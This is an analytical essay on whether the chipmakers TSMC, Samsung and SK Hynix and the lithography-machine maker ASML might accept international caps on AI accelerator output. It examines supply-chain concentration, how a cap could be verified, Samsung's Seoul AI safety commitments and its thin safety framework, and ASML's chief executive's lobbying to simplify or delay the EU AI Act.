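# What TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML Say About AI Risk, Regulation and Limits on Chip Supply

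## The companies and the idea of an output cap

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as the data-centre processors that Nvidia sells. Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not make them. Four companies in three countries do most of the manufacturing or supply what it requires: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands. Because so few firms can do this work, some of the people who fear advanced AI want to slow its development by limiting chip production. One way would be an output cap, which is an agreed limit on the number of AI accelerators, or the total computing power of those accelerators, that manufacturers may produce in a given period, whoever the buyer is.

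Any serious negotiation over an output cap would need to include the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the chip companies are among the largest businesses. What the companies' leaders have said and done about AI danger, AI law and limits on supply is therefore some guide to whether consent is possible.

### From lithography machine to finished accelerator

TSMC starts with a bare silicon wafer and a customer's design. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit onto it. Chemical steps fix the pattern, and the process repeats for each layer, dozens of times in all. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser ones.

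ASML sells both EUV and DUV machines and is the only company that makes EUV machines. In DUV it has two Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. A chipmaker without EUV can approximate fine layers by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML's customers keep the machines they have bought, so if deliveries stopped, chip production would stop growing long before it ended.

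TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms design, and its market share depends on what is counted. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the market for pure contract manufacturing in the third quarter of 2026, against 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share for the year to be 44% of a broader market that also includes packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips. Neither figure isolates accelerators, so a better number for those is TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors). That share is about 90%, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It*.

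Other manufacturers could make some of the processors, but they would be slow to take over production. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before the first TSMC device of that generation was due. But those were a laptop chip and a phone chip. An accelerator is far larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect, and a process with a middling yield (the share of chips that work) becomes ruinously expensive. Counterpoint Research still regards yield as the problem Samsung must fix before it wins advanced orders.

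The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data fast enough. HBM is a stack of memory chips on a base chip that connects them to the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make it at scale. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in Park (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The brokerage Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so it is weaker evidence than the second-quarter shares.

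Swings that large in a year mean that either Korean company can take over much of the other's business, but no other company could replace both. Micron is too small. China's CXMT has 9% of the whole market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, but has yet to threaten the Korean lead in the more expensive kinds, according to Counterpoint analysts cited in Park (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

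Last, the processor and several HBM stacks go side by side onto a common base. TSMC also does most of this packaging, using a method it calls CoWoS, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or yield. So for a typical accelerator, TSMC both makes the processor and packages it with the memory, which makes TSMC harder to replace than its share of wafers alone would suggest.

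### What a cap would do, and how it differs from an export control

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest published version of an output cap, as part of a plan for how governments could build a "pause button" for AI training. Authorities would define a "high-performance AI chip" by computing density, memory bandwidth or performance on a standard test. Countries or blocs would then divide a production quota among their own manufacturers, under an international agreement or an alliance of chip-producing states. The paper's examples are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

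A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to essential supplies such as lithography machines. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would check compliance by comparing the log with factory output and shipments. The proposal is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's coordination of oil production.

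The proposal doesn't specify the size of the quota or which products it would cover. SK Hynix makes no accelerators, so a quota on finished accelerators would affect it only by reducing orders, while a quota on HBM would limit its output directly. ASML makes no chips, but to enforce the quota it would have to stop supplying any chipmaker that cheated.

An export control is a legal limit on selling a product to certain countries or buyers. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish export controls, which act on purchasers and keep chips away from dangerous ones, from production controls, which act on chipmakers and limit total volume. When chips are scarce, an accelerator that TSMC's customer may not ship to China goes to a buyer in Texas instead, and the factory produces just as many. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that export controls target countries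 and organisations because governments cannot reliably see what buyers do with the chips, and that they give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. A cap that left China out would carry the same risk, and SMIC and CXMT would be the obvious beneficiaries.

A shortage is also different from a cap, though in 2026 it can look like one. Euronews' *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales* (2026) reports that ASML has warned its planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. That limit rises every time a company finishes a factory, whereas a cap would still restrict output after the factory was ready.

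However, a cap would limit only new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, all of which could keep running. Better algorithms also get more from each chip every year, so a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust quotas as risks and stockpiles change, which solves the problem in theory but would require chipmakers to negotiate the quotas repeatedly.

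Caps remain a minority idea even among people who want binding treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two and tracking of chip production in six. One of the two with caps is the pause-button paper, which Koopmanschap also worked on. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full paper behind the draft treaty with the 90% figure. The notes to that treaty describe continued production under monitoring as preferable, because chips have large benefits outside AI research. They present a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible.

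### Where a cap could apply and who could count

Output is easiest to count at ASML, which ships a few dozen bus-sized EUV machines a year. But limiting machines would restrict future chipmaking capacity, not this year's output. It would also affect phone processors and ordinary memory as well as accelerators, since manufacturers use EUV for all of them. The draft treaty treats equipment more strictly than chips, on the grounds that a chip lasts a few years while a production line can make chips for many. That seems the right priority when a country might join an agreement, build up an industry and then leave.

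An output cap would be difficult to apply at TSMC because AI chips would have to be separated from the company's many other products. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025 and made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production that year, according to supply-chain figures in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video. A cap on advanced wafers would therefore mostly affect other products, though the 12% share is likely to rise as AI designers move to newer processes. A cap on accelerator processors alone is workable, since TSMC knows which design it is printing and inspectors could recognise the chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

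The same four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM and about 90% of its advanced packaging. A limit on either would affect little besides accelerators, so these are the natural places to measure output. Accelerators are nearly complete at the packaging stage, so one can also count whole units there or add up their computing power. HBM deliveries from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would provide an independent check. For example, if TSMC reported a million accelerators but the memory makers had shipped enough stacks for two million, the difference would need an explanation.

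Neither measure is perfect. Memory stacks hold more with each generation, so a cap on memory would have to count capacity rather than stacks, and it would miss the AI chips that a few firms already build without HBM. A cap that counted chips but ignored their power would encourage bigger chips.

The proposed inspection methods are conventional. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site checks that a factory is producing no more than "a maximum number of chips". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds custody records for components along the supply chain, inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking chips from fabrication to installation, with controls on transfers and factories, would be technically sufficient today because so few plants exist. They do not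 assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. The attitudes of the four companies are one such obstacle, because every method listed here requires a manufacturer to grant access or a government willing to compel it.

### Whose words count, and for how much

No statement by any of the four companies for or against an output cap has turned up in news coverage, though a remark in a Korean or Taiwanese interview may have been missed. The available evidence concerns AI danger, AI law, export controls and expansion plans, so any position on a cap has to be inferred from it.

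C.C. Wei signed TSMC's letter to shareholders for 2025 as chairman and chief executive, and he was still in charge this December, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). Y.J. Mii, who had led research at TSMC for years, became its co-chief operating officer in 2024. Christophe Fouquet became ASML's chief executive in 2024 and still held the post in June 2026, when *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reported his views on Europe.

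In South Korea, Lee Jae-yong, a grandson of Samsung's founder, became executive chairman of Samsung Electronics in 2022. Kwak Noh-jung became chief executive of SK Hynix the same year. Chey Tae-won, who became chairman of its parent company, SK Group, in 1998, speaks for a much wider set of businesses. Korean groups often reshuffle their executives at the end of the year, and the titles of Lee, Kwak and Chey, like Mii's, may have changed since their appointments.

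Some of the companies' statements deserve more weight than others, as two of Wei's about TSMC's capacity show. *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) describes how, in December 2026, he told an audience that included customers and equipment makers that ASML and other toolmakers were to blame for the wafer shortage. The remark was partly a joke that flattered or teased everyone in the room, and he risked nothing by making it. His letter to shareholders, by contrast, came with a forecast of 16 to 17 million wafers for 2026. Investors trade on such figures, and because TSMC has shares listed in New York, they can sue under American law over misleading statements. The law protects forecasts that carry proper warnings, so liability makes executives careful but does not guarantee accuracy.

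Lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, so a paragraph about possible AI regulation in an annual report may reflect caution more than opposition. In a lobbying letter, by contrast, the company has chosen the subject and wants a particular result. The letter is good evidence of what the company dislikes, but not of how much harm the law would do, because lobbyists often exaggerate.

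How much a speaker risks by making a statement matters more than how warm it sounds. An executive who calls AI dangerous at a conference gives up nothing, while one who said his company should sell fewer accelerators would quickly hear from shareholders, so the second remark would deserve far more attention. A signed pledge, such as the voluntary one Samsung joined in Seoul in 2024, falls between the two. It can't be enforced in court, but it is public, so outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

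Conduct is the best check on all of these, though it too has to be interpreted with care. A company that stops selling to a Chinese customer because the law forbids the sale has shown that it obeys the law, but not that it would have agreed to that law beforehand or would agree to a cap on its sales to everyone. Its behaviour while a rule is still open to negotiation is better evidence of what it would agree to than its compliance afterwards.

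## Samsung and the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Samsung is the only one of the four companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI developers. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Under one of the promises, a developer must abandon an AI model if it cannot make the model safe enough. Samsung also develops AI models and signed in that role, so its signature is little evidence that it would accept a cap on its chip output.

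### What the signatories promised

The Commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight numbered undertakings. A signatory must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a general promise to avoid serious harm would not be enough.

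The company may keep developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework describing how the company measures severe AI risks and what it will do when they become too high. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

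Under the Commitments, the company makes nearly all the decisions. It chooses the thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results. Governments and outside experts may contribute "as appropriate", but they cannot overrule the company, and there are no penalties. In the UK government's press release announcing the Commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

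The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The press release quotes an executive, co-founder or adviser from every signatory except Samsung, Mistral and Naver.

Nvidia joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, together with the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) noted that Nvidia, principally a hardware company, was joining Samsung on the list. These additions remain the latest change in the update log of the UK government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

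TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are not among the twenty signatories. The Commitments are for companies that build frontier models, and a foundry or a maker of lithography machines would have had almost nothing to promise, so the three companies' absence is not evidence that they refused to sign.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, a day after the Commitments, Samsung joined another voluntary agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), at a forum in Seoul. Six of the fourteen founding companies were Korean: Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. The others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Salesforce, Adobe and Cohere. Cisco joined that August.

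SK Telecom, a phone company, is a sister firm of SK Hynix. Its signature does not bind SK Hynix, and SK Telecom did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. So no SK company is among the signatories, which promised to stop building a model they cannot make safe.

The Business Pledge is much easier to keep. Companies agree to have internal policies for finding weaknesses in their AI, using evaluation results and responding to safety incidents. They also agree to work on watermarks for AI-generated content, help small businesses and train students. The pledge sets no risk thresholds and doesn't commit companies to stop anything. It "recognizes" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a United Nations resolution and a G7 code of conduct, and the companies say they will work in line with all three. This ties the pledge only loosely to the Commitments, and Kakao or Adobe could hardly have read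 it as a promise to set their own thresholds.

Two other passages are in tension with a limit on chip output. The companies commit to "sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art AI models and systems, and they support governments' efforts to provide equitable access to computing resources. A cap would make computing scarcer. A company could still reconcile a cap with equitable access by arguing that a quota should leave enough chips for poorer countries, though the pledge was not written with scarcity in mind.

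Samsung's own publications mention the Business Pledge, the easier agreement, but not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a Samsung web page updated in June 2026, says that the company joined the pledge in Seoul and fulfilled it in February 2025 by taking part in the Paris summit and announcing an AI Safety Framework. Samsung (2026) gives the same account in the AI chapter of its latest sustainability report.

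This is odd, because the Commitments call for a published framework by the Paris summit, while the Business Pledge requires no framework and sets no such deadline. Samsung's document matches the Commitments in type and timing, but Samsung credited it to the Business Pledge.

There may be an innocent reason, which is that people at Samsung simply remember the Business Pledge better. It had six Korean signatories against two for the Commitments, and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, presented it in person, as The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* reported. A less flattering explanation is that the framework satisfies the Business Pledge but not the Commitments. Whatever Samsung's motive was, the framework does not satisfy the Commitments.

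### What Lee Jae-yong told the summit

Samsung's chairman spoke by video to the leaders' session on 21 May, alongside heads of government and ten other private-sector participants. He said that AI was reshaping how people live and work, that it was essential to use it responsibly, and that minimising its misuse and maximising its benefits "must be a global conversation". He also promised to cooperate on international standards, according to the remarks Samsung released, which Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) carried.

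Samsung's Lee warned of misuse. In the reported parts of his speech, he did not mention AI escaping human control, thresholds or slowing down. Naver founder Lee Hae-jin was more specific at the same session. He worried that a handful of AI models would shape how future generations see their history and culture, and hinted that Naver would publish its safety framework the following month.

Lee spoke of chips as a way to spread AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, he said Samsung's low-power semiconductors had helped companies offer AI services at lower cost and with less energy, and he wanted Samsung's technology to bring the benefits of AI to all companies and societies. A cap on the output of those semiconductors would be hard to reconcile with that goal.

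Lee also risked little by making the statement, since South Korea's president was co-chairing the session and any large Korean company would have said something similar. His emphasis was different in July 2026, when he spoke at an AI summit in San Francisco, again with a Korean president present. He said that by combining their strengths, South Korea and the United States could "innovate faster, grow bigger, and solve more challenges" (Choi, 2026). We can't tell from either speech what Lee would do if someone proposed a quota, but the later one is closer to what might be expected from someone selling memory chips during a shortage.

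### Samsung's AI Safety Framework

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* concerns "on-device AI", meaning models that run on a phone, television or appliance instead of in a data centre. Samsung trains such models. According to its summary of training datasets, it uses public, licensed and synthetic data to build generative AI for functions on its devices.

The framework describes two processes. In "data and model governance", staff check the quality of training data, look for privacy problems and keep records of each dataset and model. They also assess each model for fairness, transparency and accountability. In "safety evaluation and red teaming", they run public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and then attack the model themselves to find weaknesses.

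The red teaming has four phases. Evaluators and developers first decide which threats matter for the model. They then assess its risks, choose benchmarks and design adversarial tests. Next they run the tests in an isolated environment, some by hand and some automatically, and compare the results with those of reference models. Finally, they write a report and plan a second assessment to confirm that the developers have fixed the problems.

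This is reasonable practice for a company that puts a language model in a phone, but it is not what the Commitments describe. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the usual subjects of a frontier framework as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Samsung's framework discusses none of these as severe risks. Its nearest equivalent is the "malicious attacks" that might affect a user's device. The ethics page adds "dangerous information" to a list of risks that Samsung tests for but does not define the term, which could cover instructions for a weapon or for something much milder.

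The framework has no thresholds either. Samsung can compare a model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model, but the framework sets no score at which a risk becomes intolerable. When a test reveals a problem, the development team chooses the remedy it thinks fits best, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one. Switching means not deploying the original model, so the framework allows Samsung to hold a product back, but it never requires Samsung to do so or to stop developing one.

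The framework puts Samsung's AI Strategy Team in charge of data, model life cycles and safety processes. Above it, according to the ethics page, an AI Governance Council supervises development and takes important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung has two chief executives and does not specify which one chairs the committee. According to the 2026 sustainability report, key issues go to a board committee that includes all the independent directors. Without a threshold to enforce, however, the directors are not a real check on management, because they can only ask whether it has thought about the problem.

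Samsung has barely changed the framework since. The 2026 report describes the same two processes with the same four supporting components (models, data, tools and governance). It also mentions assessments of the impact on fundamental rights, which the original five-page document did not. More than a year after the Paris deadline, it still does not include severe risks, thresholds or a rule for stopping.

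Samsung's phone models are far behind the frontier, so thresholds for biological weapons would be a formality. That is a fair defence, but Samsung could have put it in writing. Cohere, a Canadian developer that is also well behind the leaders, excluded nuclear risks and self-replication from its framework and explained why, so readers can at least dispute its reasons. A signatory that thinks the Commitments do not apply to any of its models could explain why in one paragraph and promise to set thresholds if that changed.

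### How outside assessors treated it

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks leaves out Samsung. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% if it could hardly do better, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider".

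Every company scored poorly. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Nvidia, the other hardware company among the signatories, got 16%, and Naver, the only other Korean signatory, got 10%. The scores measure what the companies put in writing, not how safely they behave, and the researchers call their chosen standard aspirational.

Samsung has no score because the study covers only the twelve signatories that, in the researchers' view, fulfilled their promise to publish. The researchers name six that did not: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Samsung and IBM are the only two of the twenty signatories in neither group.

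In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) instead count eight signatories that have not honoured the promise. They do not list all eight, but the missing two can be worked out from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The survey lists the twelve companies that had published frontier policies by December 2025, the same twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. On this count, Samsung is one of the eight that have not honoured the promise.

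The disagreement is over whether a framework about phones and appliances counts as a safety framework "focused on severe risks", which the signatories promised to publish. Samsung published its framework on time, but I think the wording leaves little doubt that it is not focused on severe risks.

The scale gives no credit for anything a document omits. Samsung would get zero for "risk tolerance", which requires a company to state the most harm it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of damage from a cyberattack. It would also get zero for its missing thresholds, but some credit for red teaming and for naming a responsible team. A total near Cohere's or Naver's seems plausible, but this is a guess and should not be cited as an assessment.

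The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It checked whether each had carried out every part of the promise and found that ten had not. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. The group's announcement does not give Samsung's grade.

Samsung does not respond to any of these assessments on its 2026 ethics page or in the AI chapter of its sustainability report. The closest it comes is the true but irrelevant statement that it has fulfilled the Business Pledge.

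### Whether the wording reaches Samsung's chips

In a sense, the Commitments bind the right company, because the signatory is Samsung Electronics, which includes the memory and foundry businesses. In 2025 the division that contains those businesses earned 24.9 trillion won in operating profit, compared with 12.9 trillion for the division that sells phones, televisions and appliances. The promise does not extend to everything Samsung Electronics sells, though it would be remarkable if it did.

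The commitments do not cover chips. The signatories undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, and a sentence near the end restricts every mention of models and systems to frontier ones. Chips do not qualify as "systems" because the definition requires a system to be general-purpose and to perform a wide variety of tasks at the level of the best models. A stack of memory chips cannot do this, and neither can an accelerator without a model running on it.

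The commitments also impose no duty concerning customers. Suppose OpenAI found that a new model had crossed one of its thresholds and that no safeguard would help. OpenAI would have promised to stop, but Samsung could keep shipping high-bandwidth memory for the data centre where OpenAI had trained the model without breaking any promise. The same is true of Nvidia and its accelerators.

Only one clause could help advocates of caps. Under it, thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". Samsung has therefore agreed in advance to align its thresholds with any treaty on dangerous AI that South Korea joins. However, these thresholds are for the risk that a model poses, so a treaty quota on memory chips would bind Samsung only through Korean law.

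### From signature to consent

One can still reasonably argue that Samsung's signature is a sign of willingness to accept limits. Samsung has publicly accepted that some AI could be too dangerous to build, and that a company should then give up the product, whatever it has already spent. It has accepted that international agreements should influence where the limit lies. It has also agreed to share with governments details of its safety work that are too sensitive to publish, which is a small step towards the access that inspectors of chip factories would need. None of this obliges Samsung to support a cap, but it would be awkward for the company to oppose one by arguing that severe AI risk is imaginary or that governments should not set limits.

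Samsung also attended the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, then signed both agreements in Seoul and brought a document to Paris. Many companies stayed away, so Samsung's repeated participation suggests that it isn't hostile to the whole idea of international AI governance.

Samsung gave up little by making these commitments, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap on chip supply. It promised to stop developing a kind of model that it does not make, based on thresholds it would set and tests it would run. A cap would apply to the products that earn most of its money, and someone else would set the limit and have inspectors count the output.

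Samsung did not publish the thresholds it had promised, though doing so would have taken only a few weeks of staff time. If a company will not carry out the easy part of a voluntary agreement, its signature is poor evidence that it would volunteer for something expensive. I would put more weight on this than on anything in Lee's speech.

Companies that took the Commitments more seriously have also found them hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems, in which a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. This slightly strengthens the case for a cap, because a cap would also bind SK Hynix and Micron. Samsung would not lose customers to them by complying, though it would still sell less memory than it could make.

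On balance, the signature is better evidence of Samsung's relations with its government than of its view of AI. South Korea hosted a summit, and Samsung signed the commitments offered there. It might well do the same if the government wanted a cap, though at present the presidential office is promoting the country as a "trusted manufacturing base for AI semiconductors". A promise about customers would be far better evidence of Samsung's own willingness to accept limits. For instance, Samsung could undertake, without a treaty, to withhold memory from any developer that crossed its own published threshold and continued anyway, which would put actual sales at risk.

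## ASML and the EU AI Act

ASML did not sign either of the Seoul agreements, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has signed two public appeals about European regulation. Neither is about chip production. In July 2025 he and dozens of other business leaders asked the European Commission to delay much of the EU's AI Act by two years. In May 2026 he and six other chief executives called for simpler digital rules.

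The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, followed that August. The rules for "high-risk" systems were to come last. These systems include software that analyses CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and toys.

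The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems mostly address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak protection against attack, so the label can mislead anyone interested in catastrophic risk. The duties for general-purpose models are closer to the concerns behind an output cap. Thirteen independent specialists wrote a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet those duties. According to King & Spalding's *No Stop the Clock for the EU AI Act* (2025), the code covers transparency, copyright, safety and "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

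### The July 2025 letter

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published its "Stop the Clock" letter on 3 July 2025. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet) reported that more than 40 chief executives backed the letter, and the coalition's website now lists 58 names. These include the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, and several trade associations.

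The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. They wanted it to cover the rules for general-purpose AI, which were a month away, and the high-risk rules, due in August 2026.

The signatories' main practical complaint was that companies would have to obey the Act's rules before its standards and guidelines were finished and its code of practice was published. Without the detailed specifications in a technical standard, a company must interpret the law for itself and may get it wrong. They also objected to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulations, which they thought would hurt both the companies that develop AI and every industry that wanted to use it.

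The two-year pause was also meant to leave time for "further simplification", so they expected lighter rules at the end of it. They did not argue that AI was harmless or should go unregulated. They counted "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and wrote that AI must be subject to "simplified and practical regulation". They did not discuss what might go wrong during two years without the rules.

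Critics responded on 9 July with the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (5Rights Foundation and others, 2025). It had 52 signatories, according to EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025). They were academics, other experts, and consumer and civil-rights groups. They opposed any delay and blamed industry for the late standards that industry was now citing as a reason to wait. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and warned that reopening a law after years of negotiation would undermine the legal certainty the business leaders said they wanted.

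The charge about standards has some merit when applied to industry as a whole. If companies can slow down the standards and then get the rules postponed because the standards are late, they have little reason to hurry. But the critics did not accuse ASML in particular, and a start-up that had no part in slowing the standards still cannot follow them until they exist.

The business leaders had a weaker case for delaying the general-purpose rules. They lost their most specific reason for a pause when the Commission received the final code on 10 July, a week after their letter. Enforcement was also further off than the August date suggests. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that it would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

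The critics defended fundamental rights and consumer protection, while the business leaders worried about competitiveness. Neither group discussed AI that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

### The May 2026 article

Fouquet wrote his second appeal with the chief executives of Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. It appeared in newspapers in eight countries on 5 May 2026, and ASML (2026) published the full text on its website. The seven wrote that Europe was losing competitiveness every day, partly because of "unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules". They thought digital policy was the clearest example, because more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, Europe was still debating regulation while others were putting AI into robots and other physical systems.

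The executives wanted the EU to reduce and simplify its digital rules so that they worked as "agile guardrails" instead of "rigid, detailed requirements". The only detail they gave was that companies should keep the contractual freedom to share data, protect intellectual property and use AI in industry without overlapping constraints. Much of the article is about other subjects, including requests for easier mergers, more private capital, closer links between civil and military research, and a forum where business and political leaders could meet regularly.

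They did not name the AI Act, but given the timing, they almost certainly had it in mind. Sterling's *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* noted that the EU was about to resume talks on streamlining the Act and that their article followed a meeting with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The seven companies have also formed a standing lobby group, the European Tech Creators. According to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, the group has direct access to von der Leyen, which critics object to.

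The article does not mention AI safety, misuse or severe risk. The dangers it describes are to Europe's prosperity, social cohesion and technological sovereignty. This omission is weak evidence of the executives' views, since a short opinion piece about competitiveness would not normally discuss biological weapons. They reveal more when they write that Europe's approach should be "we do not regulate ahead of innovation" and that Europe should shape standards by building and deploying technology. Applied consistently, that principle would rule out an output cap, because a cap is meant to take effect before dangerous systems exist.

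Fouquet has been blunter when speaking for himself. In November 2025 he told a Dutch television programme, "Redo regulation, undo regulation, stop red-taping every single thing," according to AnySilicon's *ASML Is Staying in Europe* (2025). He was talking about the business environment in general. Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*, a 2026 interview from a technology event in Antwerp, reports that he thinks the EU should scrap or revamp the AI Act.

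Scrapping the Act would go well beyond what he had signed. But "scrap or revamp" is the reporter's paraphrase, and it could mean anything from repeal to a substantial rewrite. Fouquet also objects to detailed direction from Brussels on matters unrelated to AI danger, such as the Commission's plans to steer strategic chip projects (Sterling, *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*). His hostility to the Act may therefore come more from a general dislike of bureaucracy than from any opinion about AI risk.

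### What the EU changed

The Commission initially refused the request. On 4 July 2025, the day after the letter, Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock," and ruled out a grace period. Foo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, reported that he based the refusal on the deadlines already in the law. The general-purpose AI duties began on 2 August, as scheduled.

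The Commission gave way on the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, when it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as CV screening would not fully apply until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree on the changes in April 2026 but had reached a deal by 8 May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July.

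| Rules | Original start | Start after a two-year delay | Start under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

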